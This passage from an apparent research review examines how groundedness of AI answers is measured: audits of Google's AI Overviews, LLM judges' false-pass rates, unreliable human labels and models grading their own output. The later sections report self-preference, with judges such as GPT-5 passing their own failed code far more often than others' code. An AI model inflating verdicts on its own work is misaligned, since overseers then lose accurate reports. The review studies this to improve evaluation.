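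| Result | Answers | Share of 1,609 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

The overviews answered 91% of the questions correctly, but more than half of those correct answers contained something the cited passages didn't support. A developer who accepted only fully grounded answers would have rejected 842 correct ones.

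Webb reports that 630 correct answers were fully supported, but not how many of the 137 incorrect answers were. The share of fully supported answers that were correct could therefore be anywhere from 82% (630/767), if all the incorrect answers were fully supported, to 100%, if none were. The counts for individual claims are more complete.

| Share of all 4,876 claims | In correct answers | In incorrect answers |
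|---|---|---|
| Supported | 63% | 4% |
| Unsupported | 29% | 4% |

Supported claims were only about six percentage points more likely than unsupported claims to come from correct answers (63/67 = 94% versus 29/33 = 88%). Because the published percentages are rounded, the true gap could be anywhere from about four to eight points. About half of the claims in incorrect answers were supported, so a wrong answer can easily contain well-sourced details.

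Groundedness checks can still catch some errors. The Decoder describes an AI overview that said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it cited the hall's website, which lists him as a member. A competent judge would reject that claim because the cited source contradicts it.

"Correct" refers only to the question asked, so an overview that gives the right opening year for a museum but the wrong founder counts as correct. The 94% and 88% are therefore not the shares of claims that were true. The judge also compared each claim only with the passages the overview had quoted, so it may have missed support elsewhere on the cited pages. Oumi couldn't know exactly what text Google's model had received.

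There are other reasons for caution. Webb reports a hand check of HallOumi on only 25 accurate overviews, with no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Oumi sells a service for building such judges, so it benefits if people believe they need one. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that at least one model had got wrong, which makes them harder than average. Google prefers a fact-checked version about a quarter of the size, but Webb reports that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other.

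Webb also compares two generations of Gemini on 158 questions for which Oumi got overviews from both. The share of correct answers rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. A developer who tracked only groundedness would have thought the newer model was worse.

### An audit of 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues found much higher support in a larger study. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 trending searches, 7,583 of which produced an AI Overview. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into claims and compared 98,020 of the claims with the full text of the cited pages. It classified 11.0% of these claims as unsupported. Every claim had support in 41.9% of the overviews that the researchers could check.

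The audit divides the unsupported claims into three kinds. For 2.7% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the overview, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with one another. The largest group, at 7.0%, is labeled "omitted", meaning that no cited page mentioned what the overview said. One example is a claim that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket-selling site. These "omitted" claims are additions by the model. The audit doesn't measure the omissions that make a grounded answer misleading, which are facts missing from the answer itself.

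Some of the claims marked as unsupported probably had support or were true. The researchers couldn't read social media pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. On weather and climate searches, only 48% of claims had support, mostly because Google takes temperatures and forecasts from live data, and the figures on the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. Those overviews were often correct when Google produced them, even though the judge marked their claims as unsupported.

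The audit also rated the general credibility of the cited websites on a scale from 0 to 1, where Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. Xu and colleagues report that source quality and claim support were largely independent. If that is right, citing better websites won't by itself make a model represent them more faithfully, and a high groundedness score is little evidence that the sources deserve trust. A credibility rating applies to a whole website, so even a good one doesn't establish that a particular sentence on it is true.

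### Health answers against physicians' criteria

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, looked for a link between groundedness and accuracy in medicine. In September 2026, they searched Google for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Physicians had already written marking criteria for each question, which gave points for what a good answer should include and deducted them for specific errors. GPT-4.1 marked Google's AI Overviews against these criteria, and a version of HallOumi checked whether the cited pages supported each statement.

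The share of supported statements had almost no correlation with the marks for accuracy and completeness (rank correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points, compared with 39.2% for those with them. Agnoli and colleagues offer several possible explanations, which their data can't separate. The cited pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus. The model may also rely mainly on what it learned in training, or write the answer first and then look for matching citations.

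Despite this result, supported medical claims may still be more likely to be true than unsupported ones. Of the accuracy points the overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. A groundedness score doesn't count a missing warning, so a weak correlation is expected with these criteria. Mistakes by the two judges would weaken it further. On short, single questions, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.06.

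Missing content can matter as much as an error. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, reports an audit of 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. Agnoli and colleagues cite it for the finding that the vast majority of overviews omitted basic medical safeguards. An overview could describe a remedy exactly as its source does, leave out when to call a doctor, and still score 1.0.

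The three studies of AI Overviews report very different levels of support, partly because they used different questions, judges and source texts.

| Study | Questions | Text compared | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Short factual questions | Quoted passages | 33% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full cited pages | 11% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Full cited pages | 43% of cited statements, after correction for the judge's errors |

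### Grounding and recall are different skills

*The FACTS Leaderboard*, published in December 2025, scores 15 models on FACTS Grounding and on a recall test of 2,104 factual questions that models must answer without searching. Wikipedia contains all the answers, but the researchers kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed.

| Model | Grounding | Unaided recall |
|---|---|---|
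| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second of the 15 models on grounding but answered fewer than a third of the recall questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth on recall and second to last on grounding. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.28, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small group. A model's grounding score is therefore a poor guide to how well it answers recall questions.

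A low recall score doesn't always mean that a model states falsehoods. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of the questions, and about half of the answers it gave were correct. Models also lose points on the grounding test for using information from outside the source, as when a model corrects the date in the Eiffel Tower leaflet.

The same conflict appears in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), an entry in a competition to answer scientific questions from retrieved documents. GPT-5.5 generally led on the competition's own measures but scored only 0.417 for faithfulness to the documents it cited. It picked out the relevant documents well but took most of the details from its training. The team's own system lost points on some of the competition's measures because it declined to answer when the documents didn't contain the information.

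### Why groundedness is still worth measuring

A grounded answer gives the reader something to check. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* argues that people who use such systems for knowledge-intensive work often care more about being able to verify an answer than about whether it happens to be correct. An accountant can sign off on a model's figure after finding it in the ledger, but not just because the model is usually right. Elliott could investigate the oil company because there was a website to examine, and the company's phone numbers listed online matched those of a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office.

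According to earlier research that Agnoli and colleagues cite, people rarely check AI Overviews against their sources, yet they trust a model's answer more when it has citations. The benefit is therefore greatest where checking is part of someone's job.

Groundedness also makes errors easier to fix. If a chatbot repeats a mistake from a handbook, someone can find and correct the passage, and future answers that draw on it should then be right. An error from the model's training is harder to fix because there is no such passage to correct.

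A high groundedness score is the strongest evidence of accuracy when a system answers only from vetted sources, such as a hospital's current guidelines. Suppose a perfect judge gives a claim-level score of 0.98, meaning that the sources support 98% of claims. If 99% of the supported claims rest on correct passages, at least 0.98 × 0.99 = 97% of all claims are true, even if every unsupported claim is false. If only 80% rest on correct passages, the minimum drops to 78%. Vetting the sources can therefore matter far more than raising the score from 0.98 to 1.0.

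*IRB* (2026), a method for building factual benchmarks automatically, provides some evidence that sources matter this much. Every model tested did well when the search system found all the right documents, but correctness fell sharply when it didn't. Models that could answer a question correctly without documents tended to keep that answer when given the wrong ones, and those correct answers would receive low groundedness scores.

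## How often do judges pass unsupported answers?

Most of the calculations so far assume the judge makes no mistakes. Real judges pass some ungrounded answers, which raises the score, and reject some grounded ones, which lowers it. To count these mistakes, researchers need a labelled sample, a set of answers that both people and the judge have marked. Each answer falls into one of four cells, depending on whether people marked it as grounded and whether the judge did.

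| | Judge passes it | Judge rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| People mark it as grounded | Correct pass | False alarm |
| People mark it as ungrounded | False pass | Correct rejection |

Sensitivity is the share of grounded answers the judge passes, and specificity is the share of ungrounded answers it rejects. A judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60% rejects 5% of grounded answers and passes 40% of ungrounded ones.

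Overall accuracy, the share of answers on which the judge agrees with people, can hide false passes when most answers are grounded. If 95 answers in 100 are grounded, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate but misses all five unsupported answers. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports that a detection method called SAC3 had an accuracy of 86% to 90% on replies from mental health chatbots by labelling every reply as free of hallucinations. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem because a judge that passes everything scores only 50%.

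People also have to label answers that the judge accepted, because any false passes are among them. For *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts audited the questions on which an automatic checker had flagged something. The researchers could use that audit to estimate how often the flags were right, but they needed a separate expert check of accepted claims to estimate how many errors the checker had missed.

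### The FACTS Grounding judge tests

The developers of FACTS Grounding have published two tests of their judges against human labels. In the first, Jacovi and colleagues describe a sample of 402 answers, 87% of them grounded, although their error rates fit 344 grounded answers and 62 ungrounded ones. They tried seven prompts with each judge and chose the one with the highest macro-F1, which weights grounded and ungrounded answers equally. Even with the chosen prompts, the judges passed from a third to more than half of the ungrounded answers.

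| Judge with its chosen prompt | False passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% of ungrounded answers | 17% of grounded answers |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |

With one of the rejected prompts, GPT-4o passed 61 of the 62 ungrounded answers (98%). Its accuracy was still 84%, compared with 81% for the chosen prompt, which caught 42 of the 62. A stricter prompt that told GPT-4o to double-check every sentence cut false passes to 18% but raised false alarms to 39%.

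Those models date from 2024. The second test, in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, from December 2025, includes newer ones and uses 320 different answers. It reports each judge's recall, or sensitivity, which here is the share of grounded answers it passed, and its precision, the share of passed answers that are grounded. The reported percentages are consistent with 252 grounded answers and 68 ungrounded ones. On those counts, GPT-5's recall of 72.62% means that it passed 183 of the grounded answers, and its precision of 89.27% means that it passed 205 answers in total. It therefore passed 22 of the 68 ungrounded answers and rejected the other 46.

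The table below gives the same reconstruction for several judges. The raw score is the share of all 320 answers that the judge passed, before any correction for its errors. A perfect judge's raw score would be 0.79.

| Judge | Prompt | Grounded answers passed (of 252) | Ungrounded answers rejected (of 68) | Accuracy | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Older | 249 | 10 | 80.9% | 0.96 |
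| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Older | 233 | 23 | 80.0% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Older | 234 | 19 | 79.1% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chosen) | Newer | 210 | 33 | 75.9% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 (chosen) | Newer | 183 | 46 | 71.6% | 0.64 |
| A judge that passes everything | None | 252 | 0 | 78.8% | 1.00 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro with the older prompt was the most accurate combination in the test, but it rejected only 10 of the 68 ungrounded answers. It would have given the whole set a score of 0.96, although only 79% of the answers were grounded. A pass from this judge is also very weak evidence that an individual answer is grounded, since 81% of the 307 answers it passed were grounded, compared with 79% of the whole set.

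The two judges chosen for the benchmark were less accurate than a judge that passes everything. They were still the better choice because Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49% of the ungrounded answers (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) and GPT-5 caught 68% (56% to 78%). These rates are rough because there were only 68 ungrounded answers.

The prompt mattered as much as the model. GPT-5 rejected 19 ungrounded answers with the older prompt and 46 with the newer one, which the paper describes as only slightly modified. The newer prompt also led to 51 more false alarms. Both chosen judges raised more false alarms than they made false passes, so their raw scores were too low. A published score can therefore be too high or too low, and correcting it requires both error rates.

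A judge's error rate may differ from one set of answers to another. The three original judges also took the second test with the older prompt, and all did much worse. GPT-4o's false passes rose from 32% to 71%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 45% to 72% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 56% to 85%. The second set may contain subtler errors, or the prompts may have differed in a way the paper doesn't describe. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge will be as reliable on a company's own documents as it was on a benchmark.

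### When the averages agree but the verdicts don't

A judge's average can be almost exactly right even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and an AI judge, GPT-5.4, rated the groundedness of its answers from 0 to 2. The human average was 1.632 and the judge's was 1.667, or 0.82 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

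The judge and the human consensus gave the same rating to only 28 of the 39 answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40, a level usually called moderate. The judge rated some answers too high and others too low, so the averages nearly matched. If all 11 disagreements had gone the same way, the averages would have differed by at least about 0.28. The sample is small, and kappa tends to be low when most items get the same rating, which the average of 1.63 out of 2 suggests happened here.

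Errors that cancel out matter little if the university wants only an average score for JAMN Bot. They matter more if it uses the judge to block individual answers, or to compare JAMN Bot with another chatbot for which the judge's errors don't cancel out. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic metrics misestimate the accuracy of different systems inconsistently, so a judge may overrate one system and underrate another. Even for JAMN Bot, the judge's average was close to the human average only for groundedness. When GPT-5.4 rated whether the answers were correct, its average was 1.442, compared with 1.240 for the human raters, and kappa fell to 0.14.

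### Tests that insert known errors

Researchers can avoid some of the labelling by inserting the errors themselves. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, changed one fact in the source passages for each of 275 questions. In one example, they changed the rise in attendance at the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, in Caitlin Clark's first season from 48% to 35% everywhere it appeared. They had language models answer from the altered passages, then asked three judges (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) to check the answers against the originals.

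When an answer simply adopted the false claim, the judges caught it 84.6% of the time, so they passed about 15% of the time. When an answer contained both the false value and the true one, they caught it only 66.7% of the time, perhaps because they found the true value in the source. The 66.7% figure is based on just 45 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 79%. The judges raised no false alarms on the 14 answers where a model ignored the altered passages and gave the original fact.

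The judges also flagged many other answers, especially refusals and answers that pointed out conflicts between passages. A human reviewer checked 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that none were false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error. One answer, for example, attributed a lease-accounting rule to changes at the SEC, the American markets regulator, when the source attributed it to another body. The reviewer also checked nine apparent misses and decided that three of those answers had never adopted the false claim, so the true catch rate may be somewhat higher than 84.6%.

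These results are much better than those in the FACTS tests. The judges are newer, and the errors are probably also easier to find. Each error changes a fact central to the question, and the original passages directly contradict the changed version. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) also tested judges with inserted errors, and a majority of judges caught 87% of the faults that researchers had inserted into the actions of clinical AI agents.

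Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether scores fall as errors accumulate. They took 100 questions with known answers and wrote five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one full of mistakes. In the versions of an answer about American independence, the date changes from 4 July to 5 August 1776, then the year changes to 1781, and finally the colonies escape Spanish rule. A perfect metric would score each version lower than the one before.

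Scores from Ragas, a library that splits an answer into claims, had a correlation of −0.87 with the level of damage. Six open models that rated whole answers directly had weaker correlations, from −0.62 to −0.74. For one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation strengthened from −0.74 to −0.83 when it only split the answer into claims and a small entailment model checked them. This suggests that counting claims is a better way to measure how much of an answer is wrong, but it doesn't show that the method misses fewer single errors. The metrics compared each answer with a known correct answer instead of a source. The experiments date from 2025, so current judges may do better.

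### Which errors get through

Judges miss added details more often than contradictions. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models as judges on PARCEL, a set of 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. A language model wrote the claims in the style of the short explanations that lawyers attach to citations. Some claims match the decision, some contradict it, and some add a plausible detail that the decision never mentions. The judges had the full text of each decision.

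| Judge | False passes when the decision contradicts the claim | False passes when the decision doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Llama 3.3 70B was 81% accurate overall but passed almost half of the invented additions. This weakness matters for groundedness scores because additions are common. In Xu and colleagues' audit of Google's AI Overviews, claims were absent from the cited pages more than twice as often as the pages contradicted them.

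The models handled negation well in this test, correctly labelling claims that reversed the outcome of a case 96% of the time on average. Accuracy fell to 86% when a claim attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge or the reverse, and was lowest, at 72%, when a claim cited an earlier case that does not appear in the decision. Gemini 3 Flash's lead calls for some caution, because the researchers used the same model to extract the real examples behind the dataset and apparently to write the claims.

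Some false passes happened because the judges used information that wasn't in the source. One claim describes an appeal over "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision names only the relevant section of the traffic law, but most of the models had learned what that section covers and marked the claim as supported. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error, though a lawyer might well accept the claim. A judge that does this could also pass the corrected date for the Eiffel Tower, even though the leaflet gives a different one.

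Judges can also miss numerical errors. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector with human labels on 50 outputs from financial models. The detector missed only 1.1% of overt hallucinations but 46.6% of the errors that could be found only by checking the size of a figure. The detector relied at least partly on pattern matching, so a strong language model might do better.

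Even recent models have trouble detecting errors in reasoning. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested several judges, including OpenAI's gpt-6-sol. In two groups of test cases, gpt-6-sol caught 91% and 76% of the outputs with a single error. But on step-by-step reasoning that didn't involve arithmetic, every judge, including gpt-6-sol, scored close to chance. A judge that has trouble telling whether one step follows from another will probably also struggle with claims that combine facts from several passages, such as George Harrison's age when his album came out.

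### What the judge needs to see

A judge can miss an error because it wasn't given the text needed to detect it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the errors. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that its passages didn't contain enough information, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the reply found no error in three attempts. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the error.

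The three researchers, who work at the company Hosho, then measured the effect on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 sets of human-labelled claims. Half of the claims were supported. Three judges had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source documents, not far above chance, and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. Using a more expensive model didn't make up for missing documents. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the documents all three judges scored within about two percentage points of one another.

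With the documents, the judges wrongly flagged 15% of supported claims, down from 43%. Together with their balanced accuracy of 77.5% to 79.5%, this implies that they still passed 26% to 30% of unsupported claims.

Long sources are a particular problem for judges. On summaries of long documents, giving the judge the source raised its balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge couldn't use a document of that length. Selecting the relevant text first may help. On RAGTruth, a judge that saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, with slightly more false alarms. Those sources were much shorter than a book or a long contract, so the result may not hold for documents that long.

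Giving a judge extra material can make it less accurate, even when the material is correct. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a good human-written summary alongside a news article, it wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% without the summary. The judge seems to have treated the summary as the standard and rejected true details that the summary left out. Adding a reference answer to a judge's prompt could therefore lower the groundedness score even if the answers being scored stay the same.

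### Hard cases and groups of judges

*FaithBench* (2024) contains summaries chosen for their difficulty: automatic detectors had often disagreed on them. Detectors available then were right only about 50% of the time. A year later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on the same benchmark, using OpenAI's o3-mini with a prompting method called FaithJudge. Neither figure measures how judges perform on ordinary summaries, most of which are easier.

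Using several judges may help, since they often miss different errors. Only 8 of the 3,396 PARCEL claims were misjudged by all seven models, and Demir and Canbaz suggest majority voting. But on *FaithBench*, a majority vote of four models scored 80.2%, worse than o3-mini alone. If most of the judges are lenient, they will outvote a judge that catches the error.

### How reliable are the human labels?

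These error rates assume that the labels are right, but some labels are wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used language models to pick out suspect cases from fact-checking benchmarks. Human annotators then reviewed those cases and classified 159 as ambiguous, 117 as mislabelled and 68 (20%) as real errors by the model. The share of real errors would be higher in a random sample of disagreements between model and label, because the researchers were looking for doubtful labels.

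People also overlook small errors in otherwise accurate text. *Averaging Bias* (2026) lists sentences that human annotators had marked as faithful but in which a later manual review confirmed mistakes. One sentence implied that a vote was unanimous, when the source said only that "the ayes have it", meaning a majority was in favour. Another distorted a figure for sales-tax collection. All five judges in the study flagged both sentences, but those flags would have counted as false alarms against the original labels.

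Other disagreements come from the rules about what needs support. In a small sample of claims that a judge had rejected, *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) found that about 38% were conversational or linking remarks. One remark, that outcomes had to be assessed case by case, fairly summarized several documents but didn't appear in any of them. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that judges told to check faithfulness often rejected true additions to a short reference answer. Telling them to check factual correctness instead, and to distinguish missing information from contradictions, greatly reduced the problem for most judges.

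How often people agree depends on the rating scale. *Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, Microsoft, 2026) reports that human experts agreed on 89% to 93% of pass-or-fail ratings, about as often as Rashkin and colleagues' annotators did, but on only 60% to 70% of ratings from 1 to 5. Those experts rated qualities such as relevance, not groundedness. A judge's ratings can also vary when the input is identical. In the same tests, GPT-4.1 rated one input 100 times and gave it a 3 in 40 runs and a 4 in the other 60.

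Agreement also depends on which answers are rated. The three people who rated JAMN Bot's answers agreed almost perfectly on groundedness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.894 (1 is perfect agreement). Farinas and colleagues report that their alpha was only 0.661 when they rated answers to the same questions from another version of the same model. Three language models that judged those answers had a slightly lower alpha of 0.608.

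In some studies, judges do match people. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) found that, on all three measures of hallucination, its judge agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. It would be unreasonable to expect closer agreement on cases where careful readers disagree.

However, doubtful labels probably can't explain most of the false passes in the FACTS tests. Suppose people had wrongly marked 5% of the truly grounded answers in the second test as ungrounded. Those errors would account for about 13 of the 68 answers labeled ungrounded, and a perfect judge would pass only those 13. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68, and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 58.

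## What changes when a model grades its own output?

A developer with access to one strong model may use it to both write and judge answers. This can raise a groundedness score in three ways.

The best-known bias is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A groundedness judge with it would pass its own ungrounded answers more often than equally ungrounded answers from other models.

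A judge can also share a misconception with the writer. Suppose the chatbot with the Eiffel Tower leaflet adds that Gustave Eiffel designed the tower himself. The leaflet doesn't mention a designer, and two engineers at Eiffel's company drew the first design. If the judge learned the same misconception in training, it may rely on that belief instead of the leaflet and pass the claim, no matter who wrote the answer.

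Many systems discard the answers that a judge rejects. If the same judge then scores the remaining answers, the result will be close to 1.0, even if a different model wrote them, because the judge has already passed all of them.

### Why a raw gap proves little

Two papers from 2024 offered explanations for self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested models on news summaries and found that those better at recognizing their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued that judges favour text whose wording they find easy to predict, which often includes their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still disagree about the cause, and that some doubt that most of the reported effect is a bias at all.

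Early studies measured self-preference by comparing the scores a judge model gave its own outputs with those it gave other models' outputs. This leaves doubt about whether the preference is a bias, because a strong model that rates its answers above a weak model's may be right.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simulated judge that scores each answer at 0.8 times its true quality, plus 0.25 if the judge wrote the answer. The bias is therefore 0.25 in every row of the table below, but the raw gap ranges from almost zero to twice the bias.

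| Quality of own answer | Quality of other answer | Score for own answer | Score for other answer | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Comparing a judge's ratings of its own work with human ratings isn't enough to show that it favors itself, because some judges are lenient with everyone. A sound test has to account for both the quality of the answers and the judge's general leniency.

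### Studies that control for quality

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge's choices with a "gold judgment", the combined verdict of three models unrelated to the ones under test. Its DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the gold judges pick it. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, it picked its own 52.3% of the time, while the gold judges picked Qwen's 54.5% of the time. If anything, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so comparing the two models' choices without the gold judgment would have suggested slight favouritism.

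The gold judgment only roughly approximates human opinion. It matched people's choices on 74 of 100 comparisons, although the overall win rates were close (66% and 63%).

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings instead. Their statistical model is, in simplified form:

judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + self-bias + family bias

Here *a* reflects the judge's general leniency and *b* how closely it follows the human ratings. The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own outputs, and the family term only to outputs from related models. They fitted this to 5,364 outputs from nine models, each rated by three people on six qualities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own outputs higher than the human scores warranted, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured outputs from related models. The self-bias was only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference in score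 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size.

One of the six qualities was faithfulness, defined as reflecting the input without adding unrelated information. Mistral Large favoured itself more on faithfulness than on other qualities, but Llama 3 8B marked its own faithfulness down heavily, although people saw little difference between the models. A model that grades its own groundedness may therefore score it too low. Most judges also showed less self-bias on summaries than on open-ended questions, which is mildly reassuring for groundedness. However, the summarization datasets were older and may have been in the models' training data.

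Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pose the sharpest challenge to the earlier findings in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They point out that a model that got a maths problem wrong will probably struggle to judge anyone's answer to it, so its vote for its own wrong answer could be a guess. They therefore took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse. They count as self-preference only the votes the judge gave its own answer beyond those it gave the substitute.

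They applied this check to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the individual results were still statistically significant. On the news summaries from the 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, the effect reversed. GPT-4 preferred its own inferior summaries 49% of the time on one dataset and 47% on the other, but preferred other models' inferior summaries 67% and 70% of the time. These results come from only 59 and 104 examples, and another language model, GPT-5, judged which summaries were inferior.

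### Where the studies disagree

Chen and colleagues found much less self-preference in larger models. The DBG score fell from 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, to 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. Roytburg and colleagues reused answers that Chen and colleagues had released and found the opposite. They estimated self-preference at −0.2 points for the smallest model, 9.2 for the 14-billion model and 11.9 for one with 32 billion.

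The likely explanation is that the two measures treat guessing differently. The smallest model chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. If such a model's answers should win 8% of comparisons but it picks them in half, its DBG score is 42 points without any favouritism. Guessing and favouritism both make a self-graded score misleading, but they need different remedies, and replacing a judge that guesses with another weak judge won't help.

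Most of these experiments asked a judge to choose between two answers, whereas a groundedness judge usually passes or fails one answer at a time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested pass-or-fail judging on criteria that a program can check. The paper divided each judge's false-pass rate on its own outputs by its false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

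On simple instructions, such as a ban on commas, 11 of the 12 judges were more likely to pass their own failed outputs than those of unrelated models, but the difference was clear for only two. Results on computer code were far more extreme. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed outputs as those of unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts were right overall. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was 1.8 times as likely.

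Good programmers make mistakes that are hard to spot, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the calculation within groups of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. This is hard to reconcile with the small remainder that Roytburg and colleagues found, though they tested older models on other tasks. Controlling for difficulty also can't rule out repeated errors, because if GPT-5 misread a problem when writing the code, it might well misread it the same way when judging the code.

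The direction of the bias also varies between models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of roughly equal quality from 20 models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no measurable preference. In 74% of comparisons, LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer regardless of which answer came first, against a baseline of 43% for similar answers by other models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%. Subtracting the same amount from every self-graded score therefore could not correct the bias across all these models.

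### Telling the judge whose text it is

To separate authorship from writing style, Chae and colleagues had ten models each pick sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 instead of writing text. The models then rated their own and one another's sets on a scale from 1 to 7. When the sets were unlabeled, seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average ratings. The difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and how harshly each judge rated, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar ratings.

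The researchers then added labels, some of them false. Judges rated a set 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed the set to "another language model", regardless of the true author. On a 0-to-1 scale, that difference is about 0.07, more than enough to raise a score from 0.90 to 0.95. Six of the ten judges both raised their ratings for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as someone else's.

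In a second test, with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the rating for feasibility. Neither experiment had right answers to check against, so the label's effect on groundedness verdicts is unknown. Its effect on ratings is still a good reason not to begin a judge's prompt with "Check your previous answer".

### The choice of judge can matter more

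In FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues report that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. This gap is not adjusted for answer quality, so some of it may reflect better answers. The table compares self-preference with ordinary differences between judges, using the three judges' scores for one another on the public prompts before evasive answers were filtered out.

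| Answers from | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
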